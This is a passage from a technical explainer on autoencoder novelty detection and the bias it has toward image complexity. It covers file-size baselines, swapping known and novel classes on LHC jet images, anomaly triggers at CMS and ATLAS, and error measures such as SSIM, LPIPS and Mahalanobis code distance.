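| FashionMNIST | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.923 | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.621 | 0.863 |
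| Traffic signs | 0.356 | 0.644 | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN, the uncorrected likelihood does almost as badly as flagging large files, and the corrected score does only slightly better than flagging small files. The well-known improvement from 0.083 to 0.950 is therefore weak evidence that the model can detect house numbers as unfamiliar. The results on faces and traffic signs are better evidence, because the corrected score does well there and file size alone does little better than guessing. CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, is a harder test, partly because some of its classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

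The small-file rule is useful as a baseline but impractical as a detector, because it misses all the noise images and requires knowing in advance that the novel images will be simpler. Serrà and colleagues write that complexity would detect novel inputs about as well as the uncorrected likelihoods. The table supports this for the simplest datasets but less so for faces and traffic signs, where likelihood scores higher by 0.2 or more. For an autoencoder, the 2-by-2 compressor is another useful baseline, because it responds to contrast as well as detail.

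### Comparing images of equal complexity

A detector that beats the baseline may still work only at some levels of complexity. To check, a developer can sort the test images into groups of similar file size and calculate the AUROC within each group, so that novel images are compared only with known images of about the same complexity. This can also reveal a useful signal that doesn't show up in the overall AUROC.

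| | Known errors | Novel errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple images | 0.02 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Complex images | 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| All images | all four | all four | **0.44** |

In this made-up example, every novel image has a higher error than every known image of the same complexity. The overall AUROC is still below 0.5 because most of the novel images are simple and most of the known ones are complex. A threshold that rises with file size would perfectly separate the novel images from the known ones. A detector can also have a high overall AUROC but perform at chance among images of the same complexity, in which case it has measured only complexity.

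Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) made a similar comparison in *AEROBLADE* for a different task, telling AI-generated images from real ones. Their method passes an image through the autoencoder of an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder reconstructs generated images more accurately than real ones, so here a low error suggests that an image is generated. They cut images into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and plotted each patch's reconstruction error against its JPEG file size.

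The error rose with file size much more for real images than for generated ones, so the autoencoder reconstructed complex generated patches considerably better than equally complex real ones. Simple patches had low errors whether they were real or generated. The method is therefore most useful on detailed images and has more difficulty with simple generated ones such as logos, a difference that a single overall score would not have shown.

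The known and novel images need the same processing before such a comparison, because resizing an image or saving it in a lossy format changes both its fine detail and its compressed size. Ricker and colleagues found a similar problem in DIRE, an earlier detector of generated images. They suspect that only the real images in its training data were JPEG-compressed, and that the classifier therefore learned to recognize the file format.

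Matching by complexity also requires the familiar and unfamiliar images to overlap in complexity. No photograph in CIFAR-10 is as simple as a constant image, so a test on constant images cannot show whether a detector is responding to their novelty or their simplicity. Flagging them may still be right, for example if a camera has failed and returns a uniform grey, but a lower limit on compressed file size would catch that fault without an autoencoder.

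## Swapping the known and novel classes in particle-jet images

Another way to separate novelty from complexity is to swap the known and novel classes and retrain the detector. The swap changes which class is novel but not which is simpler, so a detector that responds to novelty should work both before and after it. Particle physicists ran this test on images of jets, where the novel class may be simpler or more complex than the known one.

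### Jets as images

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons at very high energy. A quark or gluon that flies out of a collision cannot travel alone, so it turns into a narrow spray of other particles called a jet. Most jets start from a gluon or a light quark. Physicists call these QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that produces them.

Top quarks are much heavier than other quarks and decay almost immediately, often into three lighter quarks that each produce a spray. If the top quark was moving fast enough, the three sprays overlap into one wide jet. A top jet can therefore have three dense cores instead of the single core of a typical QCD jet.

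A jet image maps the directions of a jet's particles onto a grid of 40 by 40 pixels. Each pixel's brightness is the total momentum of the particles that fall in it, counting only the part at right angles to the proton beam. Researchers centre, rotate and flip each jet so that similar jets line up, and scale the brightnesses to add up to 1. In *QCD or What?*, Heimel, Kasieczka and colleagues (2019) report that only 10 to 70 of the 1,600 pixels are non-zero. Top jets tend to have more non-zero pixels because they contain more particles.

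### Searching without a target

The LHC experiments have found no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012. Most searches look for one hypothetical particle at a time. In *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, Vami (2026) points out that this leaves gaps, because nobody can design a search for every conceivable signal. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets seems to offer an alternative, since it needs no description of the new particle.

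Heimel and colleagues tested this idea using top jets as the unknown class. Their autoencoder, trained only on QCD jets, detected top jets with an AUROC of about 0.89. They noted that the number of particles in a jet would be enough to identify the top jets, so the result did not show that the network had learned what makes QCD jets distinctive.

The difference matters because a new particle might produce jets that look simpler than QCD jets. In some theories of dark matter, for example, part of the jet consists of particles that leave no signal in the detector.

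### Training in both directions

Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, trained the same type of convolutional autoencoder, with a code of 32 numbers, on two classes of simulated jets, using each class in turn as the known one. Each network learned from 100,000 jets of one class and was tested on 40,000 jets of each class. The results are averages over four networks with different starting weights.

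The networks trained on QCD jets detected top jets with an AUROC of 0.912, in line with the earlier work. Those trained on top jets detected QCD jets with an AUROC of 0.365, which is worse than guessing. They still had a higher error on a random top jet than on a random QCD jet about 64% of the time.

To find out why, Finke and colleagues followed the reconstruction of one top jet during training. After one pass through the training data, the output looked like the average top jet. After 10 passes, it showed a smeared version of the brightest pixels. After about 100, the four brightest pixels were accurate, but most of the dimmer ones were still missing, and further training changed little. Squared error favors bright pixels because leaving out a pixel that is ten times dimmer than another adds only a hundredth as much to the error.

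A network that reconstructs only a few pixels has the lowest error on images with few non-zero pixels. The error rose with the number of non-zero pixels, steeply after training on QCD jets and less steeply after training on top jets. Pixel count only partly explains the lower errors on QCD jets, because they remained lower than those on top jets among images with the same number of non-zero pixels, even in the network trained on top jets. Finke and colleagues attribute this to the three-part structure of top jets, which is harder to reconstruct.

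Compared with the network trained on QCD jets, the network trained on top jets reconstructed top jets better and QCD jets worse, but the differences were too small to give QCD jets the larger error. As a simplified example, suppose the error is the sum of a fixed difficulty, 1 for QCD jets and 3 for top jets, and a penalty of 1 for unfamiliar jets. After training on QCD jets, the errors are 1 for QCD and 4 for top, so the detector works. After training on top jets, they are 2 for QCD and 3 for top, so the known jets look more novel. To work in both directions, the detector would need a penalty larger than 2, the difference in difficulty.

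### Two measures for the swap

Finke and colleagues propose two measures for this test. The first, ΔAUC, is the AUROC in one direction minus the AUROC in the other. For the standard setup it is 0.912 − 0.365, or about 0.55. An unbiased detector has a ΔAUC of 0, but so does one that performs at chance in both directions.

The second measure, ABC, is the area between the two receiver operating characteristic curves. Such a curve shows how the shares of the two classes that a detector flags change as the threshold moves. Finke and colleagues draw both curves on the same axes, with the share of QCD jets flagged along the bottom and the share of top jets flagged up the side. For the network trained on QCD jets, the area under the curve is the AUROC. The network trained on top jets should flag many QCD jets and few top jets, so its curve should stay low, and the area under it is 1 minus its AUROC.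 If the curves do not cross, the area between them is therefore

ABC = AUROC (trained on QCD) + AUROC (trained on top) − 1

The standard setup has an ABC of 0.28. A detector that is perfect in both directions has an ABC of 1. A score that doesn't depend on training, such as the number of non-zero pixels or the error of the 2-by-2 compressor in the previous section, has an ABC of 0, because its two AUROCs add to 1. ABC thus measures how much the ranking depends on what the network learned.

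### Brightness remapping and a blurred error

Finke and colleagues tried two ways to make the network learn from more of the image. One of these, brightness remapping, applies a function to each pixel's brightness that makes dim pixels relatively brighter, then rescales the image so that its values again add up to 1. They tried a square root, a fourth root, a logarithm and a step function that gives all non-zero pixels the same brightness.

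If one pixel is 1,000 times as bright as another, leaving it out of the reconstruction adds a million times as much squared error as leaving out the dimmer one. Taking the fourth root of each pixel's brightness reduces these ratios to about 5.6 and about 32.

The second remedy changes the error measure. Ordinary squared error penalises a pixel drawn one position off as much as one drawn far away. If an image has one pixel of brightness 1 and the network draws it one position too far to the left, the squared errors add up to 2, while a blank output would have an error of 1. The blurred error, which Finke and colleagues call kernel MSE, spreads the brightness of each pixel over its neighbours up to eight pixels away, in both the input and the output, and then compares the two blurred images. The shifted pixel now overlaps with the original and has a lower error than the blank output.

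| Remapping | Error | AUROC, trained on QCD | AUROC, trained on top | ΔAUC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 0.912 | **0.365** | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Square root | Ordinary | 0.919 | 0.566 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Fourth root | Ordinary | 0.744 | 0.686 | **0.06** | 0.43 |
| Logarithm | Ordinary | 0.840 | 0.662 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Step function | Ordinary | 0.404 | 0.704 | −0.30 | 0.11 |
| None | Blurred | 0.928 | 0.486 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
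| Square root | Blurred | 0.897 | 0.623 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Fourth root | Blurred | 0.589 | 0.676 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Logarithm | Blurred | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

With the ordinary error, the fourth root almost removes the difference between the two directions, but it makes the detector of top jets much weaker, lowering its AUROC from 0.912 to 0.744. The blurred error alone improves both directions a little, but the reverse detector is still no better than guessing.

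Even the improved reverse results are weak evidence of learning. After the fourth-root remapping, the network trained on top jets had higher errors on images with few non-zero pixels, so the old bias had reversed. This helps detect QCD jets, which tend to have few such pixels. Finke and colleagues compared their networks with a rule that needs no training and flags jets with few non-zero pixels. No reverse detector using the ordinary error beat this rule, and the remapped detectors using the blurred error performed about as well as it did. Among images with more than about 40 non-zero pixels, the network with the fourth-root remapping did not reconstruct top jets better than QCD jets with the same pixel count.

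The rescaling may be part of the reason for the reversed bias. After the step function, each non-zero pixel in an image with 20 of them has a brightness of 0.05, and the squared brightnesses add up to 0.05. In an image with 50 non-zero pixels, the squares add up to 0.02. A network that fails to reconstruct the same proportion of every image would therefore have a larger error on the sparser one. This would also explain why, with the step function, a network trained on QCD jets tends to have lower errors on top jets than on QCD jets, giving an AUROC of 0.404.

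### What a successful swap proves

A high AUROC in one direction can come from a bias that happens to help. Finke and colleagues conclude that even a poor autoencoder can be a good detector if the known class is easier to reconstruct. This bias is useful if the goal is only to find jets more complex than QCD jets, but it misleads researchers who treat success on top jets as evidence that the detector would find anything unusual.

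Training on QCD jets and testing on top jets was already a common benchmark when Roy and Vijay (2019) used it in *A robust anomaly finder based on autoencoders*. *Quantum-Inspired Tensor Network Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the same direction, which favours the detector because QCD jets are simpler than top jets. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, a review by Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), still lists complexity bias as a significant challenge and cites the asymmetry between QCD and top jets as an example.

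Success in both directions is better evidence, but only for that pair of classes. The normalized autoencoder in *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* (Dillon, Favaro and colleagues, 2022) scored 0.91 on top jets and 0.89 on QCD jets. Dillon and colleagues then trained it on QCD jets and tested it on two hypothetical kinds of jet from dark matter theories, one mostly sparser than QCD jets and the other with extra structure. They raised the brightness of each pixel to a power between 0.01 and 0.5. Low powers helped the detector find the sparse jets, and high powers helped it find the structured ones at strict thresholds. So even though the detector had passed the swap test, the jets it could find still depended on how the researchers prepared the images.

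*What's Anomalous in LHC Jets?* (2022) found the same dependence in three very different methods that estimate how probable a jet is, so it is not specific to autoencoders. Amram and colleagues explain that probability density changes with the scale of measurement. Suppose a quantity *y* has the density e^(−y), which is highest at zero. Its square root *z* has the density 2z·e^(−z²), which is zero at zero. An event with *y* close to zero is therefore among the most typical on the *y* scale but among the least typical on the *z* scale. Squared reconstruction error also depends on the scale, so choosing a brightness scale means making an assumption about the anomaly. Amram and colleagues also cite a proof that no statistical test can be sensitive to every possible deviation.

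### Autoencoders in LHC triggers

Autoencoders now help select which LHC collisions to record. The beams cross 40 million times a second, far too often to record everything. A first filter, the level-1 trigger, must select collisions within a few microseconds. At CMS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments, it discards 99.75% of collisions (Kennedy 2025, *CICADA*). Nobody can recover a discarded collision, so a trigger that selects only expected signals could permanently lose evidence of new physics.

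CMS has two anomaly triggers. AXOL1TL uses a list of jets, muons and other reconstructed objects, while CICADA uses a coarse, image-like map of deposited energy. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two triggers selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. Almost 740 million of these, less than a fifth, passed no other level-1 trigger.

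Only some of the triggers use reconstruction error. To save space on the chip, AXOL1TL originally ran only the encoder and computed its score from the code. Its fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses squared reconstruction error, as Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. CICADA runs a small network that predicts the score of a larger autoencoder. ATLAS, the other large experiment, has a trigger called GELATO. According to Addepalli (2026), its first stage runs only an encoder, and its second stage uses reconstruction error and runs in software. Giacalone gives GELATO's rates as 1 collision per second at the first stage and 0.1 at the second, against targets of 500 and 10.

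These triggers tend to select busy collisions. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges a preference for collisions with many objects and high total momentum, which ordinary triggers typically collect already. Xie (2025), in *Calibration of a Generic Event-Level Anomaly Detection Trigger (GELATO)*, checked the first-stage score on six sets of simulated collisions. The score generally rose with jet momentum, and in most sets the highest scores were concentrated among collisions with many jets. It had no consistent relationship with the combined mass of the two leading jets.

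Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025) point out in *DECADE* that even an ideal novelty detector would favour busy collisions to some extent, because ordinary collisions become much rarer as momentum and the number of particles increase. Correlations like Xie's cannot separate the effects of rarity and complexity. Swapping the roles could help here too, by training the same network on busy collisions, such as simulated top-quark pairs, and testing whether it flags quiet ones.

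CMS also checked whether AXOL1TL selects known particles. Among the selected collisions with pairs of muons, the J/ψ and the Z boson stand out, and the trigger favours the rarer Z more strongly. Vami takes this as evidence that the trigger concentrates on events that would interest a physicist. But the Z is also more energetic, so a trigger that simply favoured energetic collisions could give the same result.

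Comparing the trigger with a simple baseline is more informative. The baseline here is H_T, the sum of the jets' momenta at right angles to the beam, which corresponds to the pixel count. The autoencoder does more than add up these momenta, at least for several hypothetical signals. Giacalone reports that, in simulations of those signals, the fifth version of AXOL1TL kept a larger share of the signal than an H_T trigger while selecting fewer collisions in total.

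CMS also found low H_T in the collisions that only its anomaly triggers kept. This is weaker evidence, because another trigger keeps every collision above a fixed H_T, so any collision that only the anomaly triggers keep must be below that threshold.

Developers can also reduce the bias directly. Martínez Suárez (2026) describes in *ARTEMIS* an ATLAS autoencoder whose inputs are all scaled to a similar size so that none has too much influence on the error. Brightness remapping has much the same purpose.

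Another option is to vary the error threshold with mass. Heimel and colleagues found that the 5% of QCD jets with the highest errors had masses concentrated around 200 GeV, while QCD jets as a whole peaked at about 50 GeV. In a search that kept only high-error jets, such a peak could look like a new particle. Vami describes a CMS search of recorded data in which the threshold on an autoencoder's error therefore varies with the combined mass of the two jets. Neither this method nor the four others in the search found a significant signal.

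Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis apply the same idea to triggers. They set a separate threshold for each combination of the momenta that ordinary triggers use, so that the same share of ordinary collisions exceeds the threshold for every combination. In simulation, the share of the autoencoder's selections that ordinary triggers would have missed rose from 83% to 95%. The trigger also caught many more low-momentum photon pairs, but slightly fewer pairs in collisions with several jets and high H_T. The correction removes dependence only on the variables that the developers choose, and it equalizes the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate.

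## Measuring the mismatch in pixels, features and latent distance

The blurred error that Finke and colleagues used on jets is one of many ways to compare an image with its reconstruction. The choice of measure can determine whether a detector works, because the squared error can be very small even when the network has replaced a defect with normal material. Some detectors therefore compare patches or a classifier's features instead of single pixels, and others also check where the input's code lies in latent space.

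### Squared error, SSIM and LPIPS

Squared error compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows instead. For each window it takes the mean brightness of the two images (m₁ and m₂), their standard deviations (s₁ and s₂) and their covariance (s₁₂), and multiplies three terms:

luminance = (2m₁m₂ + c₁) / (m₁² + m₂² + c₁)

contrast = (2s₁s₂ + c₂) / (s₁² + s₂² + c₂)

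structure = (2s₁₂ + c₂) / (2s₁s₂ + c₂)

The small constants prevent division by zero. With brightness between 0 and 1, common values are c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009. Identical windows have an SSIM of 1, and a lower value means a worse match.

*Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity To Autoencoders* (Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with three pairs of patches that all have a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. The pairs below also have this error.

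| Input patch | Reconstruction | Squared error | Luminance | Contrast | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform black | Uniform mid-grey | 0.25 | **about 0** | 1 | 1 |
| Black and white checkerboard | Uniform mid-grey | 0.25 | 1 | **about 0** | 1 |
| Checkerboard of 0.25 and 0.75 | The same, inverted | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | **about −1** |

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes an input image and its reconstruction through a network trained to classify photographs, then compares the resulting features at each position. It can detect a change in texture that barely alters any single pixel. However, it misses differences that those features don't capture, and features learned from photographs may not suit medical scans.

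### Shifting an image by one pixel

Suppose an image 32 pixels wide is black on the left and white on the right, and the reconstruction is perfect except that the edge lies one pixel too far to the left. One column in 32 is wrong by 1, so the mean squared error is about 0.031. Now suppose the input has a stain ten columns wide that darkens the surface by 0.1, and the network removes it. The error is 10 · 0.01/32, or about 0.003, which is a tenth of the error from the harmless shift.

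The shift lowers SSIM much more in some windows than in others. SSIM is 0.82 in a window 11 pixels wide and centred on the edge. It falls almost to zero in a window that only just reaches the edge, because one patch is uniformly black while the other has a white column.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested whether people notice such shifts by showing 30 participants pairs of images side by side. The participants judged 80.7% of pairs with a one-pixel shift to be the same, compared with 93.3% of identical pairs.

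The researchers then tested the measures on sets of one reference image and two distorted versions. They shifted both distorted versions sideways and counted how often the shift changed which one a measure ranked closer to the reference. The table gives the results for images 64 pixels wide, along with a score for how well each measure agrees with human judgments on the unshifted images.

| Measure | Changed, 1 pixel | Changed, 2 pixels | Changed, 3 pixels | Agreement with people |
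|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12.3% | 23.1% | 28.8% | 62.9 |
| SSIM | 13.1% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 63.1 |
| LPIPS | 6.8% | 8.9% | 9.7% | **69.8** |
| Ghildyal and Liu's LPIPS | **3.5%** | **4.8%** | **6.8%** | **69.8** |

SSIM is no more stable than squared error here. On images 256 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes the ranking in only about 3% to 4% of cases for the first three measures, so the advantage of LPIPS is small until the shift grows. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) also found that a two-pixel shift lowered a multi-scale version of SSIM's agreement with people by more than seven percentage points but hardly affected LPIPS.

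A measure that ignores shifts will tend to miss a fault that is itself a small displacement, such as a component soldered slightly out of place.

### Defects in fibres and fabrics

Bergmann and colleagues trained two autoencoders with identical layers on defect-free images of nanofibres, the material that Boracchi and colleagues had inspected with sparse codes. One used squared error for training and for finding defects, and the other used SSIM for both. The pixel-level AUROC was 0.688 with squared error and 0.966 with SSIM.

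Both networks replaced the defects with normal-looking fibres. The squared error hardly showed this, because the new fibres were about as bright as the defects they replaced. The experiment changed the score and the training together, so it does not separate the effect of SSIM as a score from its effect on training.

The gain from SSIM varies with the material. *Autoencoders Without Reconstruction for Textural Anomaly Detection*, by Adey, Akçay and colleagues, lists results for the same two kinds of autoencoder on the five MVTec AD textures. SSIM raises the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.87 on carpet but only from 0.51 to 0.59 on tile, and it makes no difference on wood, where both autoencoders score 0.73. The average across the five textures rises from 0.70 to 0.78.

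Adey and colleagues point out that autoencoders reproduce fine detail badly even in normal areas, a problem that a better measure does not remove. Those areas then have high errors too, which makes a defect harder to distinguish from them.

### Six measures on brain scans

In *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI*, Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024) compared six measures on the same reconstructions. They trained autoencoders on slices from 720 healthy brain scans and tested them on 1,600 slices from 80 other scans, adding a uniform circle of random size and brightness to each test slice.

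The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that lie inside the circle, and recall is the share of the circle's pixels that the detector flags. Random flagging would score roughly 0.05, because the average circle covers about a twentieth of the image.

With absolute error, the score was 0.26 for a network with a 2-by-2 grid of codes and 0.15 for one with an 8-by-8 grid (each grid position holds 32 numbers). The contrast term of SSIM reached 0.46 with the larger grid, and LPIPS reached 0.42 with either grid. Full SSIM was less useful because its structure term gave large errors in the folds of the cortex, which obscured the circle.

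Averaging LPIPS and contrast over both networks raised the score to 0.66. (The paper also prints 0.71 for LPIPS with the smaller grid. This is probably a misprint, since it would beat the combination that the researchers recommend.)

The contrast term may suit this artefact in particular because the input has a standard deviation of zero inside a uniform circle. If the reconstruction adds faint texture with a standard deviation of 0.05, the contrast term drops to about 0.26, although the average absolute error is only about 0.04. The contrast term would not have this advantage for an artefact with its own texture.

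When Huijben and colleagues applied the combined score to other local artefacts without further tuning, it scored 0.50 on smaller circles, 0.55 on swapped patches and 0.18 on thin black stripes. For blur, which affects the whole image, the score rose with the amount of blur, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Lieberman and colleagues found the opposite with compression networks, whose error was lower on blurred photographs than on clean ones. The two studies used different networks as well as different measures, but the results suggest that squared error is unreliable for detecting a camera going out of focus.

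The simulated noise, motion, ghosting and spikes also changed the background around the head, and the large errors there caused some of the high scores in this test.

### Error maps and the pixels that matter

An error map displays each pixel's squared error as an image, and many methods treat its bright areas as the novel part of the input. Feeney and Hughes tested this on MNIST by comparing error maps with saliency maps, which show how strongly the total error would respond to a small change in each input pixel. If rᵢ = xᵢ − x̂ᵢ is the mismatch at pixel *i* and *e* is the mean squared error, the saliency of that pixel is the absolute value of

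∂e/∂xᵢ = (2/n) · (rᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼ · ∂x̂ⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The first term in the brackets is the pixel's own mismatch, and the sum is the pixel's influence on the whole reconstruction. The error map shows only the first term.

For each image, Feeney and Hughes compared the ten most salient pixels with the ten that had the highest reconstruction error. More than half of the pixels appeared in both sets for 19% of the known digits and 8% of the novel ones. They also measured the distance from each salient pixel to the nearest high-error pixel. The largest of these distances in each image averaged 8.1 pixels for known digits and 8.9 for novel ones, on images 28 pixels wide.

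They conclude that error maps are not sufficient for locating novelty. The saliency map they use as a reference is also limited, because it shows which pixels influence the error, not which are novel. In principal component analysis, the residual is perpendicular to the subspace, so the sum is zero and the two maps rank all pixels identically. Both can still mislead. For example, if the known pair (3, 3) becomes (3, −1), the reconstruction is (1, 1) and both maps score the two numbers equally, even though only the second has changed.

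Images with labelled defects allow a more direct test. Using nanofibre images, Bergmann and colleagues showed that an error map can locate defects accurately when the normal material is repetitive and the error measure suits it.

### Distance inside and outside the subspace

These measures all compare the input with the output, so they cannot flag an input that the network reconstructs perfectly, such as the distant points that Bouman and Heskes constructed. The code contains information that could help detect such inputs.

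Principal component analysis shows what the error leaves out. If *x* is measured from the mean of the known data, Pythagoras' theorem again splits its squared distance into two parts:

|x|² = (z₁² + … + zₘ²) + |x − x̂|²

An input's squared distance from the mean of the known data has two parts. The code records the part inside the subspace fitted to those data, and the reconstruction error is the part outside it. Suppose the known data have a mean of zero and lie along the diagonal y = x. The input (6, 4) has a squared distance of 52, with 50 inside the subspace and 2 outside. The input (1, −1) has a squared distance of 2, all of it outside. The two inputs have the same reconstruction error, although (6, 4) is much farther from the centre of the data.

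Statisticians have long used both quantities. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) calls them the score distance and the orthogonal distance and uses them to sort outliers into types. According to *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022), industrial monitoring systems also compute both, but they divide each squared coordinate of the code by its variance in the known data. A distance of 2 therefore counts as more unusual in a direction where known inputs hardly vary than in one where they vary widely.

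The Mahalanobis distance generalises this to codes whose coordinates are correlated:

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average known code and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the known codes. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared difference by that coordinate's variance. Suppose the average code is (0, 0) and the variances are 4 and 0.25. The codes (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the average. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, so the first is one standard deviation from the average and the second is four.

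Correlation can have an even larger effect. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the squared distance is about 1.05 for the code (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1). The individual coordinates are ordinary in both codes, but the second combination is rare.

### Adding the code distance to the error

Denouden and colleagues add this distance to the reconstruction error:

novelty(x) = α · D(z) + β · e(x)

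They set α and β so that both terms have a standard deviation of 1 on held-out known images, which keeps either term from dominating. Process engineers use a similar sum. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), a paper on heating and ventilation systems, divides each of the two quantities by its own alarm limit before adding them and credits the idea to Yue and Qin.

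In Denouden and colleagues' one-digit MNIST tests, the sum improved the AUROC for eight of the ten known digits. The average rose from 0.917 to 0.928 at the code widths that worked best for reconstruction error. The largest gain was for the digit 8, from 0.778 to 0.836, while the AUROC for 5 fell from 0.920 to 0.802.

These averages understate the benefit, because a developer does not know the best width for reconstruction error in advance. The table shows the AUROC with 2 as the known digit.

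| Code width | Reconstruction error | Error plus code distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.872** | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | **0.918** |
| 8 | 0.810 | **0.929** |
| 16 | 0.827 | **0.938** |
| 32 | 0.738 | **0.932** |
| 64 | 0.696 | **0.937** |
| 128 | 0.715 | **0.871** |
| 256 | 0.699 | **0.787** |
| 512 | **0.691** | 0.662 |
| 798 | **0.652** | 0.599 |

As the code widens from 8 to 64 numbers, the AUROC of the sum hardly changes, while that of the reconstruction error alone falls by more than 0.1. A wider code lets the network reconstruct more unfamiliar digits, but the extra coordinates also give their codes more ways to be unusual. At the largest widths, the sum does worse than the error alone, probably because a 512-number code has more than 130,000 variances and covariances, too many to estimate accurately from about 5,000 training images of one digit.

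The formula also assumes that the known codes form a single cloud. If half of them lie near −3 and half near 3, the average is 0, and an input with the code 0 is scored as typical even though no known input has a code like it. Denouden and colleagues tested one known digit at a time, which avoids this problem, and left tests with several known classes to future work. *ARES* (2022) instead compares each input with its nearest neighbours among the known codes. It measures both the density of codes and the size of the error relative to what is normal in that neighbourhood, because some kinds of known input are harder to reconstruct than others.

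In a heating system, an unusually cold day may produce a distant code even when every component works as intended. The HVAC paper therefore relies mainly on the residual to detect faults.

### When unfamiliar inputs have familiar codes

An encoder maps a large space of images to a small space of codes, so many different images must have the same or nearly the same code. Some novel inputs will therefore have codes among those of familiar inputs, and the Mahalanobis distance cannot tell the two apart. In the diagonal example, the input (1, −1) has exactly the average code.

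Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that reconstruction error is most useful when an unfamiliar image has a familiar code. If the decoder turns every familiar code into a familiar kind of image, its output will differ from the unfamiliar input. An image whose code lies outside the familiar region may produce no error. For example, a network without bias terms returns an all-black image unchanged. Zhou therefore treats the error as a valid measure of novelty only after a check that the code is familiar.

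Reconstruction error can still miss an unfamiliar input in two ways. The error may be too small to notice, as when a scan differs from a healthy one only by a small lesion. The decoder may also turn codes in the known region into images of an unfamiliar kind. In Bouman and Heskes's test with the digits 0 and 1, the mixture of the two came from where the classes met, so its code was close to known ones and its error was low.

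Testing how far an image's code is from zero can fail on realistic images too. Osada and colleagues found that Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gave images of house numbers codes about as far from zero as the codes it gave the training photographs.

### Reconstructing a classifier's features

Zhou tries to satisfy both conditions by keeping the known codes in a small, well-defined region. This is difficult with pixels, because a small code cannot hold all the detail of a photograph. Zhou therefore reconstructs the features in a classifier's second-to-last layer, which leave out much of the detail that does not help distinguish the classes. Others reconstruct such features from sparse codes.

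The method works as follows:

1. A trained classifier computes the features *v* of an image. Its own weights stay fixed.
2. A linear layer converts *v* into one score per class, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a known image, one probability should be close to 1.
3. One decoder reconstructs the features from the scores, and another reconstructs the scores from the probabilities.
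4. The detector multiplies three values, which rate how high the largest probability is and how small each of the two errors is in comparison with held-out known images.

Zhou calls this layerwise semantic reconstruction. Each decoder only has to restore what one layer discarded, so the final code can be very restrictive. The method needs class labels for all training images but no examples of novel data.

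Reconstructing features requires a different error measure. Classifiers tend to produce feature vectors of smaller magnitude for unfamiliar images, and these vectors have small errors. For example, an error of 2 on a vector of magnitude 10 is larger than an error of 1 on a vector of magnitude 2, but it is a loss of only 20%, compared with 50%. Zhou therefore divides the error by the magnitude of the original vector, |v − v̂| / |v|. Sparse coding used the same idea to correct for contrast.

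The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the known data. The autoencoder in the first three columns has an extra network that restricts its codes. iSUN, like LSUN, consists of scenes.

| Novel data | Pixels | Features, plain error | Features, relative error | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.892 | 0.367 | 0.986 | **0.994** |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.894 | 0.801 | 0.952 | **0.984** |
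| LSUN, cropped | 0.700 | **0.075** | 0.981 | **0.990** |
| LSUN, resized | 0.933 | 0.805 | 0.957 | **0.985** |
| iSUN | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.948 | **0.979** |

Measuring the error in features instead of pixels makes every result worse unless the error is relative. On cropped LSUN images, the plain error ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the division that makes the error relative. Restricting the codes and decoding layer by layer add less, at most about 0.03.

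Zhou's best-known figure, an FPR95 of 0.2% on cropped TinyImageNet images, comes from a variant for which the paper reports an AUROC of 0.913. These numbers are incompatible, because an FPR95 of 0.2% implies an AUROC of at least about 0.95. A detector that accepts 95% of known images and 0.2% of novel ones ranks at least 0.95 · 0.998, or about 95%, of the pairs of known and novel images correctly. The variant pushes most scores for novel images extremely close to zero, which may have distorted the AUROC calculation. The version in the table has an FPR95 of 1.5%.

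The method's performance depends on the classifier. With a DenseNet instead of a Wide ResNet, its AUROC on the same five datasets was between 0.961 and 0.980, and competing methods often did better. Zhou explains that the classifier must make very confident predictions on known images. To get them, Zhou removed weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, and this reduced the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%.

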